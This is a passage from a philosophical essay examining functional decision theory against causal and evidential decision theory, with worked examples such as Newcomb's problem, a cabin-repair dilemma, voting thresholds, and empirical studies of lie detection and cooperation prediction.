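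If the agent responds by using ordinary probabilities, she reasons like a follower of EDT, even if she does so from the standpoint of an earlier time. She asks what she would expect others to do if she learned that her own procedure returned one answer or the other. Suppose a predictor checks for a gene that goes with two-boxing. Learning that her procedure returns "one box" would make the agent more confident that she lacks the gene and that box B is full, so she would take one box, whereas FDT is supposed to recommend taking both.

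The agent might count only what she learns about other algorithms, and ignore genes and lesions. Bentham's Bulldog answers with a new version of the smoking case. An algorithm checks whether a person has the lesion and, if so, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her decision to smoke is now evidence about the output of another algorithm, so she would abstain, although smoking still does her no harm. FDT therefore needs a measure of similarity that ignores irrelevant traits, such as a shared sense of humour, but isn't just how often two people choose alike. Bentham's Bulldog finds no plausible measure of this kind.

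One reader replied that some connections between procedures are not statistical. For example, suppose two programming languages are the same except that capital and small letters have swapped roles. We can prove that translating a program from one language to the other never changes what it does. If one twin's program is a translation of the other's, and one cooperates, then the other does too, and we can know this without any record of how often they have agreed. The reader suggested a general test, that two programs are the same in the relevant sense if knowing the output of one helps to work out the output of the other. This test works well for exact translations, but nobody can prove anything similar about two brothers. And if "helps to work out" includes merely making an answer more probable, the test is again a test of correlation.

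Another reply was that CDT has the same difficulty, because causal decision theorists carry on without settling what an intervention is or what makes one possible world closer to ours than another. However, people can test causal claims by experiment. To find out whether a switch controls a lamp, someone can flip it at random times and watch the lamp. Suppose a woman tries this with a like-minded stranger by letting a coin decide whether she cooperates. The stranger's choices will not follow the coin, but this doesn't show that there was no dependence, because the coin has replaced the reasoning that the two were supposed to share. The usual method for separating causes from correlations therefore cannot detect the relation that FDT needs.

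The essay also describes a paradox. Someone plays a prisoner's dilemma against a person who was psychologically identical to her until now and who has already defected. She should therefore defect too. But then they have made the same choice and seem to be running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate. If she cooperates, they have chosen differently, so their algorithms differ and she should defect. She doesn't know what the other player did, but Bentham's Bulldog asks what she has most reason to do given the actual facts.

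The paradox arises only if the two players' final choices determine whether their algorithms are the same. If their procedures were already the same and deterministic, she cannot cooperate while her double defects, and FDT recommends cooperating. If chance played a part, the same procedure can produce different choices, and the dependence between them is incomplete. So FDT can avoid the paradox by settling whether two procedures are the same before anyone chooses, but this requires a standard of sameness that does not rely on the final choices, which, according to the essay, is missing.

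### Pragmatic FDT

Some defenders of FDT prefer not to define sameness. Pragmatic FDT, a variant proposed in July 2026, starts from CDT's advice and departs from it only if the agent can find a likely and useful match between her procedure and some other part of the world. The match can involve relabelling, and it need only cover the kind of choice at hand. For example, two negotiators from the same culture might respond the same way to a low opening offer but have nothing else in common.

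The method has four steps, which a family decision can illustrate. Mira and her sister Tess own a cabin with a leaking roof. Each has to decide tonight whether to order $300 worth of materials, and they have no way of reaching each other. Each order would save each sister $250 in later damage. Mira's gains and losses are:

| | Tess orders | Tess does not order |
|---|---|---|
| Mira orders | $200 | −$50 |
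| Mira does not order | $250 | $0 |

1. **Find the baseline.** Not ordering is $50 better for Mira whatever Tess does, so CDT recommends it. She thinks there is a 20% chance that Tess will order, which makes not ordering worth $50 on average.
2. **Search for a match.** Mira thinks back over expenses that she and Tess decided on separately, and looks especially for cases where they disagreed. She concludes that there is a 40% chance that they make this kind of decision in the same way.
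3. **Evaluate the match.** If it holds and Mira orders, Tess orders too, and Mira gains $200. If it does not hold, there is still a 20% chance that Tess orders, and ordering is worth 0.2 × $200 − 0.8 × $50 = $0. Overall, ordering is worth 0.4 × $200 + 0.6 × $0 = $80.
4. **Adopt the match or keep the baseline.** Since $80 is more than $50, Mira orders the materials. If no match had beaten the baseline, she would have followed CDT.

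The last step contains a small mistake. The $50 baseline leaves out the possibility that the match holds, in which case Tess would not order if Mira did not. By Mira's own probabilities, not ordering is worth only 0.6 × $50 = $30. This makes no difference here, but if she thought the chance of a match was between 20% and 25%, following the method would lead her not to order even though ordering was worth more. Using the same probabilities for both options corrects the mistake.

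Pragmatic FDT sensibly lets an agent ignore any match between a brain and the US economy, because nobody has found one that anyone could use. Its advice also depends on the predictor. An agent should take both boxes if the predictor judges by nationality, and one box if the predictor runs a faithful simulation. She should usually take both if the predictor is a shrewd person with good but limited instincts, and the predictor will usually foresee this. People mostly deal with predictors of this last kind, so pragmatic FDT often gives them the same advice as CDT.

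The justification for Mira's 40% is less clear. Pragmatic FDT ignores a predictor who checks for a gene, because nobody has seen the gene change with the agent's decision. But Mira has never seen Tess's choice change with hers either; she has only seen them agree. The cases still differ, because a gene stays the same in every situation, whereas Tess has responded to many different situations as Mira did. This is evidence that the sisters decide in similar ways, but not that Tess would depart from Mira's usual pattern tonight if Mira did.

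### FDT as a search over programs

One can also recast FDT as a search over programs. The agent's policy is a program that takes in observations and returns acts. Her environment is another program, which takes in a policy, runs it wherever the situation calls for it, and returns the resulting utility. The best policy is then:

Policy* = argmax Env(Policy)

In a twin prisoner's dilemma, the environment program runs the policy once for the agent's move and again for her twin's. If the program returns 10 when both cooperate and −5 when both defect, the search selects a policy of cooperating. The search tries one program after another, so nobody has to imagine that a function returned something it did not. In this respect the approach resembles Casper's choice of source code.

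This approach doesn't help much with brains. In the twin's case, the dependence comes from a line in the environment program that runs the agent's policy to get the twin's move. To write such a program for the cabin, we would have to decide whether Tess's move comes from Mira's policy or from a separate one of her own. The formula works with either program, so it doesn't help us choose between them. The approach does show where the assumption enters, since two people who disagree about Tess can point to the line they disagree about.

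### Dependence by degrees

Several of these objections are weaker if dependence can be partial. In MacAskill's series of predictors, the value of taking one box then rises gradually, without a jump, as the predictor comes to resemble a model of the agent. The advice still switches, but only where the two options are worth the same. Procreation is also less troubling, because a father who only might have reasoned like his son has little effect on the calculation. If *q* is large enough, though, the advice is as strange as before.

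Demski gives an example of what partial dependence might look like. Suppose that 10% of Scots read the same fairy tale as children, and it shaped how they think about Newcomb's problem. If one of these readers imagines deciding differently, she might suppose that the other readers would too, but that the rest of the Scots would not. A predictor who relies on what most Scots do would probably make the same prediction anyway. This fits the idea that people can share part of a way of thinking without sharing all of it. But even if the dependence is only partial, a sceptic who thinks that functions only summarise behaviour can still object that the readers are alike because of the tale, and that one reader's change of mind would not alter its effect on the others.

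It also doesn't answer the demand for a measure of similarity. If a degree of dependence is the rate at which two people choose alike, the correlations produced by the gene and the lesion count as dependence again, and FDT becomes a form of EDT. If it is instead the probability that two people have the same procedure, there has to be a fact about whether they do. Demski suggests that dependence might be subjective, as many theorists think probabilities are. But a subjective probability is still a degree of confidence in something. Mira can be 20% confident that Tess will order the materials, and she will find out tomorrow whether Tess did. Someone has to explain what would make it true that Tess's choice depends on Mira's before Mira can be 40% confident that it does.

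## Whether a chooser needs control over its own code

Even if there is a fact about which decision procedure a person runs, the person didn't choose it. This is awkward for Casper, who says that decision theory is about which source code an agent should run. A critic could argue as follows:

1. Decision theory only tells an agent which code to run.
2. An agent ought to do something only if the agent can do it.
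3. People cannot choose which code they run.
4. So decision theory gives people nothing to do.

The second premise is hard to deny. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz imagines a man lost in the woods whose map is on a phone with a flat battery. It would be absurd to say that he ought to consult the map.

Shah raised the problem when summarising Casper's essay for a newsletter. Shah liked the source-code definition but called it imperfect, because FDT "can and should apply to humans" even though people don't control their code. Casper responded by questioning the third premise. In a reply to Casper's essay, another defender of this kind of theory rejected the first premise.

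### Habits in place of code

Casper replied that FDT applies to people in the sense that they can install new habits or ways of thinking. Casper conceded that it is hard to say when the theory applies to people, but considered the difficulties technical rather than philosophical.

People can change how they decide, within limits. Suppose Nora has a 60% chance of being a steady one-boxer and otherwise gives in and takes both boxes. She learns that a predictor will study her next year, and that months of practice would raise the 60% to 80%. One-boxers can expect $979,000 more than two-boxers, so the practice is worth 0.2 × $979,000 = $195,800 to her. She should practise unless the effort would cost her more than that.

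But this is ordinary causal advice, and a follower of CDT would practise too. If the predictor studied Nora last year, the same practice loses her $200 on average, because it can't affect what is in the box and makes her 20 percentage points more likely to leave $1,000 behind. FDT is supposed to recommend one-boxing even to someone who first hears of the predictor when the boxes are in front of her and has no time to form a habit.

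Choosing habits in advance also requires some idea of which predictors one will meet. One of Casper's readers imagined a driver who strands people in the desert so that he can rescue them for a tenth of their income every year. He strands only people he expects to pay. A habit of paying one's rescuers is valuable if most drivers are honest, and expensive if many are like him. Casper agreed that this was a hard question, but thought it was about how likely each kind of predictor is.

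### A ruler that did not write itself

Elsewhere in the same essay, Casper applies a stricter standard to the agent in Roko's basilisk. This is the worry that a superintelligent ruler of the future might torture everyone who had not helped to create it, because a policy of doing so would have encouraged people to create it sooner. Casper dismisses the worry because the ruler would not be "in control of its source code", and because nothing existed that could have followed such a policy before anyone wrote that code.

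The first reason would exclude people as well, because nobody controlled the development of their own brain. If Casper answers that people can form new habits, the ruler presumably could too, and neither could use new habits to affect what had already happened. The first reason also conflicts with what Casper says about the Bomb case, where the best code takes the box with the bomb in it. The agent there did not write its code either.

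The second reason is more limited because it excludes only dependence on events from before the agent's procedure existed. A friend or a lender who has watched someone for years is predicting a procedure that already exists, so this reason doesn't exclude most human cases. It is still stricter than FDT's other defenders accept. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares say that even a prediction made before an agent was born can depend on the agent's decision.

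A better reason to dismiss the ruler is that nobody alive today can work out what it would decide. People today are not computing its decision function, and they would behave the same if it were going to run different code. So their behaviour doesn't depend on the ruler under either definition, whether or not the ruler controls its code.

### A choice of code made by earlier code

The idea that decision theory is about choosing code would still fail even if agents were completely free to rewrite themselves. Another of Casper's readers pointed out that whatever chooses the new code must already be running on older code. If something chose that older code, it was running on code too, so either the series has no beginning or it starts with code that nobody chose.

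One reader answered that an agent never chooses its code, only how the code behaves. Another answered that an agent does choose its code, in the sense that if you pick A, your code will have been such that you picked A. The first reader objected that this is how compatibilists, who hold that a choice can be free even if earlier events determined it, have always understood choice, and saw no reason why a follower of EDT couldn't agree.

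The objection is good, because the formula is as true of a woman in the smoking-lesion case as of a one-boxer. If she lights a cigarette, her code was such that she would light it, and perhaps the lesion made it so. FDT needs a further rule about which earlier facts to vary along with the choice.

The regress refutes the first premise if we take it literally. An agent, whether machine or person, that had to choose its code before choosing anything else could never choose anything. Casper's principle makes sense as a way for an outsider, such as a designer or a teacher, to evaluate agents, but it can't describe what an agent does when it chooses.

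### Settling the output of a fixed procedure

A long comment on Casper's essay offers such a description in defense of logical decision theory, a family of theories that includes FDT. The commenter grants that supporters of each decision theory disagree about which algorithm it would be most rational to have. But according to the commenter, an agent who follows FDT determines what her algorithm returns when she decides, and doesn't choose or change the algorithm itself.

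*Cheating Death in Damascus* agrees on this point, though its wording can mislead. Levinstein and Soares write that "You have control over your algorithm", but their reason is that you are free to cooperate or defect. They explain in a footnote that FDT, like CDT and EDT, guides an agent's choice of act, not of algorithm. The agent imagines interventions on her algorithm only to compare the acts.

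The commenter illustrates this with a case that involves no prediction. A being called Omega tells an agent that it will pay her $1,000,000 if the state of the universe one minute ago logically implied that she would raise her hand now. Separately, somebody will pay her $1,000 if she keeps her hand still. The world in this case is deterministic, so its state a minute ago settled what she does.

A CDT agent keeps her hand still because, like taking both boxes, this pays $1,000 more whatever the past was like. An FDT agent raises her hand and collects the million. In the commenter's view, she controls a fact about the past without changing it. The universe always had the property, because her algorithm was going to weigh the two payments and return "raise".

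A CDT agent who could rewrite herself more than a minute before the choice would adopt an algorithm, which the commenter calls Son-of-CDT, that makes her raise her hand. In the last minute she would regard a rewrite as useless, so whether she raises her hand depends on when she got the chance to rewrite herself. An FDT agent would raise her hand without that chance, so she doesn't need control over her code.

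The case fits the same-function definition only loosely, because the universe a minute ago was not computing the agent's decision. What Omega pays for depends on her output only in the looser way that the scribe's writing depends on the calculator. The case also requires determinism, because if her choice were partly due to chance, the past would not have implied that she raised her hand.

### Betting on the past

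Ahmed had already used determinism against CDT in a case called Betting on the Past. An agent must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Agent takes Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Bet 1 is $9 better in each column, and she can't cause the past to be different, so CDT seems to recommend it. But if the world is deterministic, P is false whenever she takes Bet 1 and true whenever she takes Bet 2, so everyone who takes Bet 1 loses a dollar and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins one.

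This case is like the raised-hand case, but harder for CDT. A follower of CDT who keeps her hand still at least gets $1,000, whereas here she accepts a bet she is certain to lose. EDT also recommends Bet 2, because taking it is conclusive evidence that P is true, so the case counts against CDT without favouring FDT over EDT.

CDT's defenders can question whether the theory recommends Bet 1. In a deterministic world, an agent could have acted differently only if either the laws of nature or the entire past had been different. On Lewis's account, the past would have been almost the same and the laws would have been broken, so CDT recommends Bet 1. Cian Dorr and others hold that the laws would have been the same and the past different. If they are right, P would be true if the agent took Bet 2, so a follower of CDT can take it.

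Schwarz shows that both accounts lead CDT to wrong answers even on simpler questions. Jocasta is 99% sure that the world obeys certain deterministic laws. Someone asks her whether it does, and she wants only to tell the truth. Obviously she should say yes. On Lewis's account, if the laws hold, they would have been broken had she said no, so "no" would have been true. If they don't hold, "no" is true anyway. CDT therefore tells her to say no, because "no" would be true either way, while "yes" has only a 99% chance of being true. Dorr's account avoids this, but it leads CDT to the same mistake if someone asks her about a past event that would have been different had she said no.

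FDT does better on the first question. Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to imagine a different output while otherwise respecting the laws of nature, so an FDT agent in Jocasta's place would expect the laws to hold whatever she said, and would say yes. It is less clear how she should answer the question about the past event, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how much of the past varies with the output.

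Fusco (2023) defends CDT against a related challenge, a formal proof by the philosopher Adam Elga. Fusco compares the laws of nature to a predictor, and emphasises that an agent's view of what her acts would bring about can change as she becomes more confident about what she will do. If the comparison is fair, Betting on the Past may be no worse for CDT than Newcomb's problem. That would reassure people who already take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but probably not others.

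### Payoffs for code and payoffs for choices

An agent's lack of control over her code matters more when somebody rewards or punishes her for the code itself. The long comment on Casper's essay contrasts Omega with Alpha, a being who reads agents' source code. Alpha sends an agent to heaven only if her code works by picking the first option in alphabetical order. Alpha punishes an agent who makes the same choice by any other method.

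Followers of CDT and FDT can agree that "Alphabetizing Decision Theory" is the most useful code to have when facing Alpha, but that it would be an irrational way to make decisions. An FDT agent who can't rewrite her own code has no good option here, as in the case of Casper's mind police.

Defenders of CDT have complained that Newcomb's problem is unfair because CDT agents can't help being CDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent may not control which decision procedure she implements but still control which act it outputs. They call a problem fair if the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. Newcomb's problem meets this standard, and they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than its rivals.

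Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness exactly. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, the FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, yet Fiona can't avoid it, while an agent who follows CDT might. The game seems rigged against Fiona, but the informal definition of fairness doesn't explain why.

The distinction still answers part of the argument about control. People can't be expected to escape Alpha. But when a predictor responds only to what they choose, they can do well without different code if the code they have can return the better choice.

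### Whether anyone controls an act

A critic might still object that FDT credits agents with a power nobody has, since Fiona acts as though she could control a mathematical function and events in her own past. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT faces the same difficulty. In a deterministic world an agent can really perform only one act, but followers of CDT still imagine her performing others and recommend the best. Followers of FDT do the same with the outputs of her function, although it can return only one. Any principled reason to deny that she controls her function would also be a reason to deny that she controls her act.

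*Notes on Can you control the past*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to make this control seem less mysterious. It uses "you" to mean everything that instantiates you and has seen what you have seen. If two exact copies face the same choice, neither controls the other from a distance, because a single "you" is choosing in both places. This may help with exact copies, but it doesn't cover a predictor who works from notes about a person.

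The best reply on behalf of CDT is that agents control their acts in an ordinary sense that doesn't extend to functions. James Joyce has developed an account of this control, which *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) compares with an older one by Frank Ramsey. Joyce assumes the agent is certain that if she decides on an act, her decision will cause her to perform it. He calls this condition Efficacy. As an act comes to look better while she deliberates, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it. Believing something because it looks attractive is normally wishful thinking, but these beliefs make themselves true, so each increase in her confidence is also evidence that she is right.

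Joyce concludes that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price note that this is close to Ramsey's view that we do not try to discover the truth about our present acts, because we can make claims about them true or false. They think that Joyce and Ramsey differ mainly over whether to call an intention a belief. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* distinguishes the philosopher David Velleman's version of the idea, in which a decision is a belief about what one will do, from Joyce's, in which it is a belief about what one decides.

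Joyce used this account in 2007 to answer Richard Jeffrey, a leading evidential decision theorist. Jeffrey had come to think that Newcomb problems are not decisions, because an agent with so much evidence linking her acts to the state of the world can't see herself as choosing freely. Joyce replied that the agent can, because her deciding creates new evidence about her act that outweighs whatever she knew before. His reply also works against the suggestion that it is pointless to ask what a predictable agent should do.

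Joyce limits this freedom to the act that the agent is deliberating about now, excluding her later choices. Ramsey made the same restriction, and said that to wonder whether she will keep a resolution, a person must treat her future self as if it were someone else. The parity between CDT and FDT seems to fail here, because a decision causes the present act but doesn't cause last year's prediction or a twin's choice.

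However, an FDT agent can use most of Joyce's account. Her belief that her procedure will return "one box" also makes itself true, because the procedure returns whatever she concludes. So she has as much control over the procedure's output here and now as a CDT agent has over her act. The two theories disagree about what else varies with that output, and an account of control can't settle that disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude only that the difficulty about control gives no reason to prefer either theory.

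Schwarz offers a different explanation of why we treat our choices as free. We evaluate an option by its consequences and ignore what would have caused us to take it. A man of modest means can go to town by bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were very rich, but that is no reason to hire it. Schwarz suggests that a sensible engineer would build a robot to think the same way. The robot's basic options would be commands to its motors, and it would store information about what each command tends to cause but not about what causes the command. Otherwise the robot might choose a command because it preferred the past that went with that command, even though it cannot influence the past.

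This explains why this habit of mind is useful without assuming that anyone's choices are really uncaused. But the engineer's advice depends on the situations the robot will face. An engineer who knew that someone would copy the robot's program and use the copy to fill box B would want the robot to take that into account, even though the copying would happen before the robot chose. Schwarz's design is right for a world without good predictors, and perhaps for most situations in our world.

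### Three kinds of control

Much of the dispute comes from using one word for three different abilities.

| Kind of control | How far people have it | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one's code | Not at all | Whatever happens after the code is written |
| Training one's habits | Slowly and in part | Predictions that someone makes after the training |
| Settling one's output | Whenever deliberation guides the act | The effects of the act and, according to FDT, whatever else depends on the output |

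As a test of dependence, the source-code definition requires only that different code would have led to a different prediction. It doesn't require the ability to write one's code, although the phrase "my choice of what source code A runs" seems to suggest that it does. We can ask whether a tree would have grown taller in better soil, although the tree can't move. Similarly, we can ask whether a friend would have made a different forecast if Nora had been a different sort of person. On the de dicto reading, supposing that one's procedure had been a different one doesn't require the power to change it either.

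A chooser needs control over its own code only once Casper turns the test into advice. "Run the best code" is advice for a designer, and the nearest equivalent for a person is "form the best habits." Someone whose habits are fixed can't use either to decide what to do today.

The same-function definition requires only that a chooser can determine its own output. People can do this to the extent that their conclusions guide what they do, and partial ability is enough. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a case called Murder Lesion, in which a citizen has a gun aimed at a despot. A fifth of the population have a brain lesion that steadies their nerve, which makes them more likely to shoot, but also makes their hands shake, so they always miss. A miss makes life in the country worse by 30 units, a hit makes it better by 10, and not shooting changes nothing.

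Levinstein and Soares suppose that an automatic impulse decides for the citizen with probability *y*, and that otherwise she does what FDT recommends. When she follows FDT, shooting is worth 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2 units on average, so the recommendation to shoot adds 2 × (1 − *y*) units. As *y* rises, the recommendation matters less, but it stays the same because it has no effect when an impulse decides.

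The same is true of one-boxing. Let *c* be the probability that Nora's conclusion determines which boxes she takes, and suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate about what she finally does. Under FDT, concluding that she should take one box is worth *c* × $979,000 more than concluding that she should take both. If her conclusions guide her only one time in ten, the difference is still $97,900. Weak control makes the advice to one-box less valuable to her, but it is still good advice.

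It is often unclear which parts of a person's character belong to the decision procedure and which bypass it. Levinstein and Soares consider someone who could press a button that kills all psychopaths, and who is confident that only a psychopath would press it. If psychopathy is a disposition to make choices like this one, then whether she is a psychopath depends on her output, even though she was born that way and nothing she does can cause that to change. An FDT agent therefore does not press the button. If psychopathy instead makes people act without going through their reasoning, it is like the lesion, and whether she has it does not depend on what she concludes. A person wondering what she could infer about herself from her own choice faces the same uncertainty, and may find it harder to know her own mind well enough to resolve it than to make the choice.

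## How far one person's choice depends on another's

People can determine what they do without having written their own code, but whether anyone else's choice varies with theirs is a separate question, and it may vary only partly. Yudkowsky and Soares say that dependence weakens as a predictor's model gets worse, but they don't quantify this. The thresholds below are new calculations, not results from the literature on FDT.

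### When helping pays

Suppose that two people can each pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*, and neither sees what the other does. Let *r* be the chance that the second person's choice moves with the first person's, so that he helps if and only if she does. Otherwise his choice is independent of hers, and he helps with some fixed probability *p*. Her expected gains are:

Help: r × b + (1 − r) × p × b − c

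Do not help: (1 − r) × p × b

The terms containing *p* cancel, so she should help when:

r × b > c

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, where *c* is $1,000 and *b* is $1,000,000, the threshold for *r* is 0.1%. For Mira and her sister's leaking roof, the cost is $50 and the benefit is $250, so the threshold is 20%. If a favour costs half what it is worth, the threshold is 50%. The famous examples make FDT seem to require cooperation more often than it would in ordinary life, because their benefits are so much larger than their costs.

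Biologists use an inequality of the same form, Hamilton's rule, to say when natural selection favours helping a relative. There, *r* is genetic relatedness and *b* is the benefit to the relative. Here, *b* is what the agent herself gets back, so the argument works even if she is entirely selfish.

How often two people act alike does not measure *r*. Two strangers who each help nine times out of ten, for unrelated reasons, will do the same thing 82% of the time, although neither choice depends on the other.

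### Ten voters

Cooperation in larger groups requires more dependence between the members' choices. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can spend $1,000 to enter a voting booth and will receive $1,000,000 if and only if she and nine others all vote. If all ten follow CDT and know this about each other, nobody votes unless already convinced that the rest will. If all ten follow FDT, each votes because she expects the others to reason as she does.

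Yudkowsky and Soares don't say what happens when the voters are only somewhat alike. Suppose that each of the other nine follows the agent's reasoning with chance *r*, independently of the rest, and otherwise stays at home. If she votes, all nine join her with probability *r*⁹, so voting pays when:

r⁹ × $1,000,000 > $1,000

This means *r*⁹ must exceed 0.001, so *r* must exceed about 0.46. With 99 other voters instead of nine, *r* would have to exceed 0.93.

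These figures assume that whether one voter follows the agent's reasoning is independent of whether the others do. If her only doubt is whether the whole group thinks as she does, a 0.1% chance that all nine do is enough for her to vote. The figures also depend on what the others do when they don't follow her reasoning. If each then votes with probability *v*, she should vote when *r* + (1 − *r*) × *v* exceeds 0.46. When *v* alone exceeds 0.46, she should vote even if *r* is zero, and she should also vote under CDT.

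A real election requires a majority, not unanimity, so even a little dependence could have a large effect on the result. If a million people favour the same candidate and each has a 1% chance of following one supporter's reasoning about whether to turn out, her decision affects 10,000 votes on average. But the other candidate's supporters may reason about turnout in the same way. Her decision would then affect their votes too, and much of the effect on the result would cancel out.

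Groups that can talk don't need this kind of reasoning, because a promise that the others hear is an ordinary cause of what they do. In *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026) ran an online game in which five players move in turn and create a surplus only if the chain of cooperation holds. When players had to make a free, non-binding promise, cooperation rose substantially and more chains reached the end.

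### The same person next week

The gym example, in which getting fit is worth $1,000,000 and skipping a visit $1,000, replaces the other voters with the agent's future selves. Suppose that getting fit takes 36 visits. Let *r* be the chance that she will decide about the remaining 35 visits as she decides about today's. If they move with today's decision, she gains the $1,000,000 but gives up $35,000 of leisure later on. Going today therefore pays when:

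r × $965,000 > $1,000

The threshold is again about 0.1%. It seems reasonable to treat the later visits as one gamble here because, unlike nine strangers, her future selves share a brain, a history and most of their aims. The dependence between a person's own decisions is probably the strongest that anyone has in real life. It is still incomplete, since she can decide to make an exception next week.

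The example is less damaging to CDT than it looks. Going today may help form a habit, and if that raises her chance of completing the other visits by more than about 0.1 percentage points, a follower of CDT should go too. A deadline would also help. If she had to fit 36 visits into a year of weekly sessions, a clear-sighted follower of CDT would skip the first 16 weeks and then go every week, because each remaining visit would be necessary. She fails to get fit only if she can always put off starting until next week.

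### Catching lies

Nobody has measured *r* between two people, but psychologists and economists have measured how well people predict each other, which is related. This matters in problems like Parfit's hitchhiker, where the agent's fate depends on another person's prediction.

The largest body of evidence concerns how well people detect lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They accepted 61% of true statements and caught 47% of lies.

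These studies of lie detection don't show that some people are much better at it than average. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best individual scores were about 75%, no higher than luck would produce among so many guessers, and experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

### Predicting who will cooperate

In most lie-detection studies, an experimenter tells the speakers whether to lie. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players decide for themselves what to do and have a reason to hide their choice. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) describes the design of the classic experiment of this kind, which Frank, Gilovich and Regan published in 1993. Ninety-nine strangers talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play prisoner's dilemmas with each other. Each player earned $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected,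 while a lone defector earned $3 and a lone cooperator nothing. The players also predicted what their two partners would do, making 198 predictions in all.

The judges in Frank, Gilovich and Regan's study were right 11 percentage points more often than chance. The study defined chance as the accuracy of a guesser who predicts cooperation as often as the judges did, but at random. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, object to this benchmark. When most people cooperate, always predicting cooperation is more accurate than guessing at random in this way, and the judges did not beat that simpler rule.

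The objection is correct about accuracy, but what matters to an agent deciding how to act is whether judges predict differently for cooperators and defectors. Suppose that 70% of players cooperate and that judges predict cooperation 70% of the time. Random guessing at that rate would be right 58% of the time, and always predicting cooperation would be right 70% of the time. Judges who are right 69% of the time do slightly worse than always predicting cooperation. Yet these figures imply that they expect cooperation from 78% of cooperators and only 52% of defectors, which gives cooperators a 26-point advantage. Always predicting cooperation treats everyone alike, so nobody could gain from it by being a cooperator.

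Sparks and colleagues ran three experiments. The first found no evidence that players could predict each other, but the other two found some. They then pooled these with the 1993 study and two earlier replications, for a total of 702 players. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner was a cooperator (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). At that ratio, if players expect cooperation from half of all defectors, they expect it from about 69% of cooperators.

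If the whole gap depends on what the partner decides, and players cooperate exactly when they expect cooperation, then *r* is 0.19. In the 1993 game, cooperating cost $1 and brought the other player $2, so the threshold was 0.5. Because *r* is below that threshold even on these generous assumptions, under FDT the players should have defected.

People seem to be worse at predicting each other's choices when nobody knows that a game is coming. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes and then surprised them with a prisoner's dilemma. The students cooperated in about two thirds of their decisions, but they could not predict who would cooperate. Among people who watched the conversations on video, those who knew about the game beforehand did no better. Those who did not know came closer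 to beating chance, but their predictions were reliable only for players of the opposite sex.

A player who expects a game may already have an intention that others can detect. Before an unannounced game, the player has no such intention, so a judge has to work out how the player would decide. That is closer to what Newcomb's predictor does, and the students could not do it after ten minutes of small talk.

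### Promises on television

Game shows offer larger stakes. Belot and colleagues used 69 episodes of a Dutch programme in which two finalists each chose to share or grab a prize. The median prize was €1,683. If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that player took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. The researchers paid 169 observers to state how likely each finalist was to share, before and after the finalists spoke to each other.

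Of the finalists, 43% shared. The observers' estimates of the probability of sharing were 7 points higher, on average, for finalists who shared than for those who grabbed. The observers largely missed the best clue, a voluntary promise. *Promises and cooperation* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2010), an earlier analysis of the show, found that players who volunteered a promise were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate, while promises that the presenter asked for did not predict what a player would do. The observers raised their estimates by only about 5 points after a voluntary promise. They also could not tell sincere volunteers from liars, giving them a 56% and 53% chance of sharing, respectively.

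The finalists did not tend to choose alike, though the observers thought their choices were correlated. Both shared in 19% of episodes, compared with the 18% expected if their choices were unrelated. So talking face to face and having one finalist pick the other did not bring like-minded people together. But if a way of reasoning is common throughout a population, comparing pairs will not reveal the dependence it creates, because it is as common in one random pair as in the next.

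In a newer study, *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023) used the British show *Golden Balls*, which has the same final game and an average prize of more than £13,000. They showed people 20 clips of finalists talking just before they chose. The viewers predicted the choices correctly 54.1% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which people detect lies. Telling another group the correct answer after each clip did not help. A simple machine-learning model, trained on other finalists' faces, voices and words, was right 65.6% of the time.

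*Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* (Schniter and Shields, 2024) also found that people have some ability to predict what strangers will do. The researchers recorded students just before a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked people around the world to guess what each student would do. The guessers saw a video, a photograph, only the student's gender, or nothing. They guessed again after learning what the student had done in the first round.

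### The hitchhiker with a human driver

In Parfit's problem, the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Suppose instead that she rescues honest promisers at rate *h* and liars at rate *l*. The fare is still $1,000 and being left behind still costs $1,000,000, so paying is better when:

(h − l) × $1,000,000 > h × $1,000

With Bond and DePaulo's averages, *h* is 0.61 and *l* is 0.53. The left side is $80,000 and the right side is $610, so FDT still recommends paying. The driver judges honesty barely better than chance, but an 8-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival is worth far more than the fare.

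The conclusion changes when less is at stake. The ride must be worth more than *h* / (*h* − *l*) times the fare, and the table gives this minimum for several drivers. The third row uses the odds ratio that Sparks and colleagues calculated and assumes that the driver trusts half of all liars. The last row assumes that she rescues people as often as the Dutch observers expected them to share.

| Driver | h | l | Ride must be worth at least |
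|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's driver, 99% accurate | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 times the fare |
| Average judge of lies (Bond and DePaulo) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 7.6 times the fare |
| Player after a conversation (Sparks and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 3.7 times the fare |
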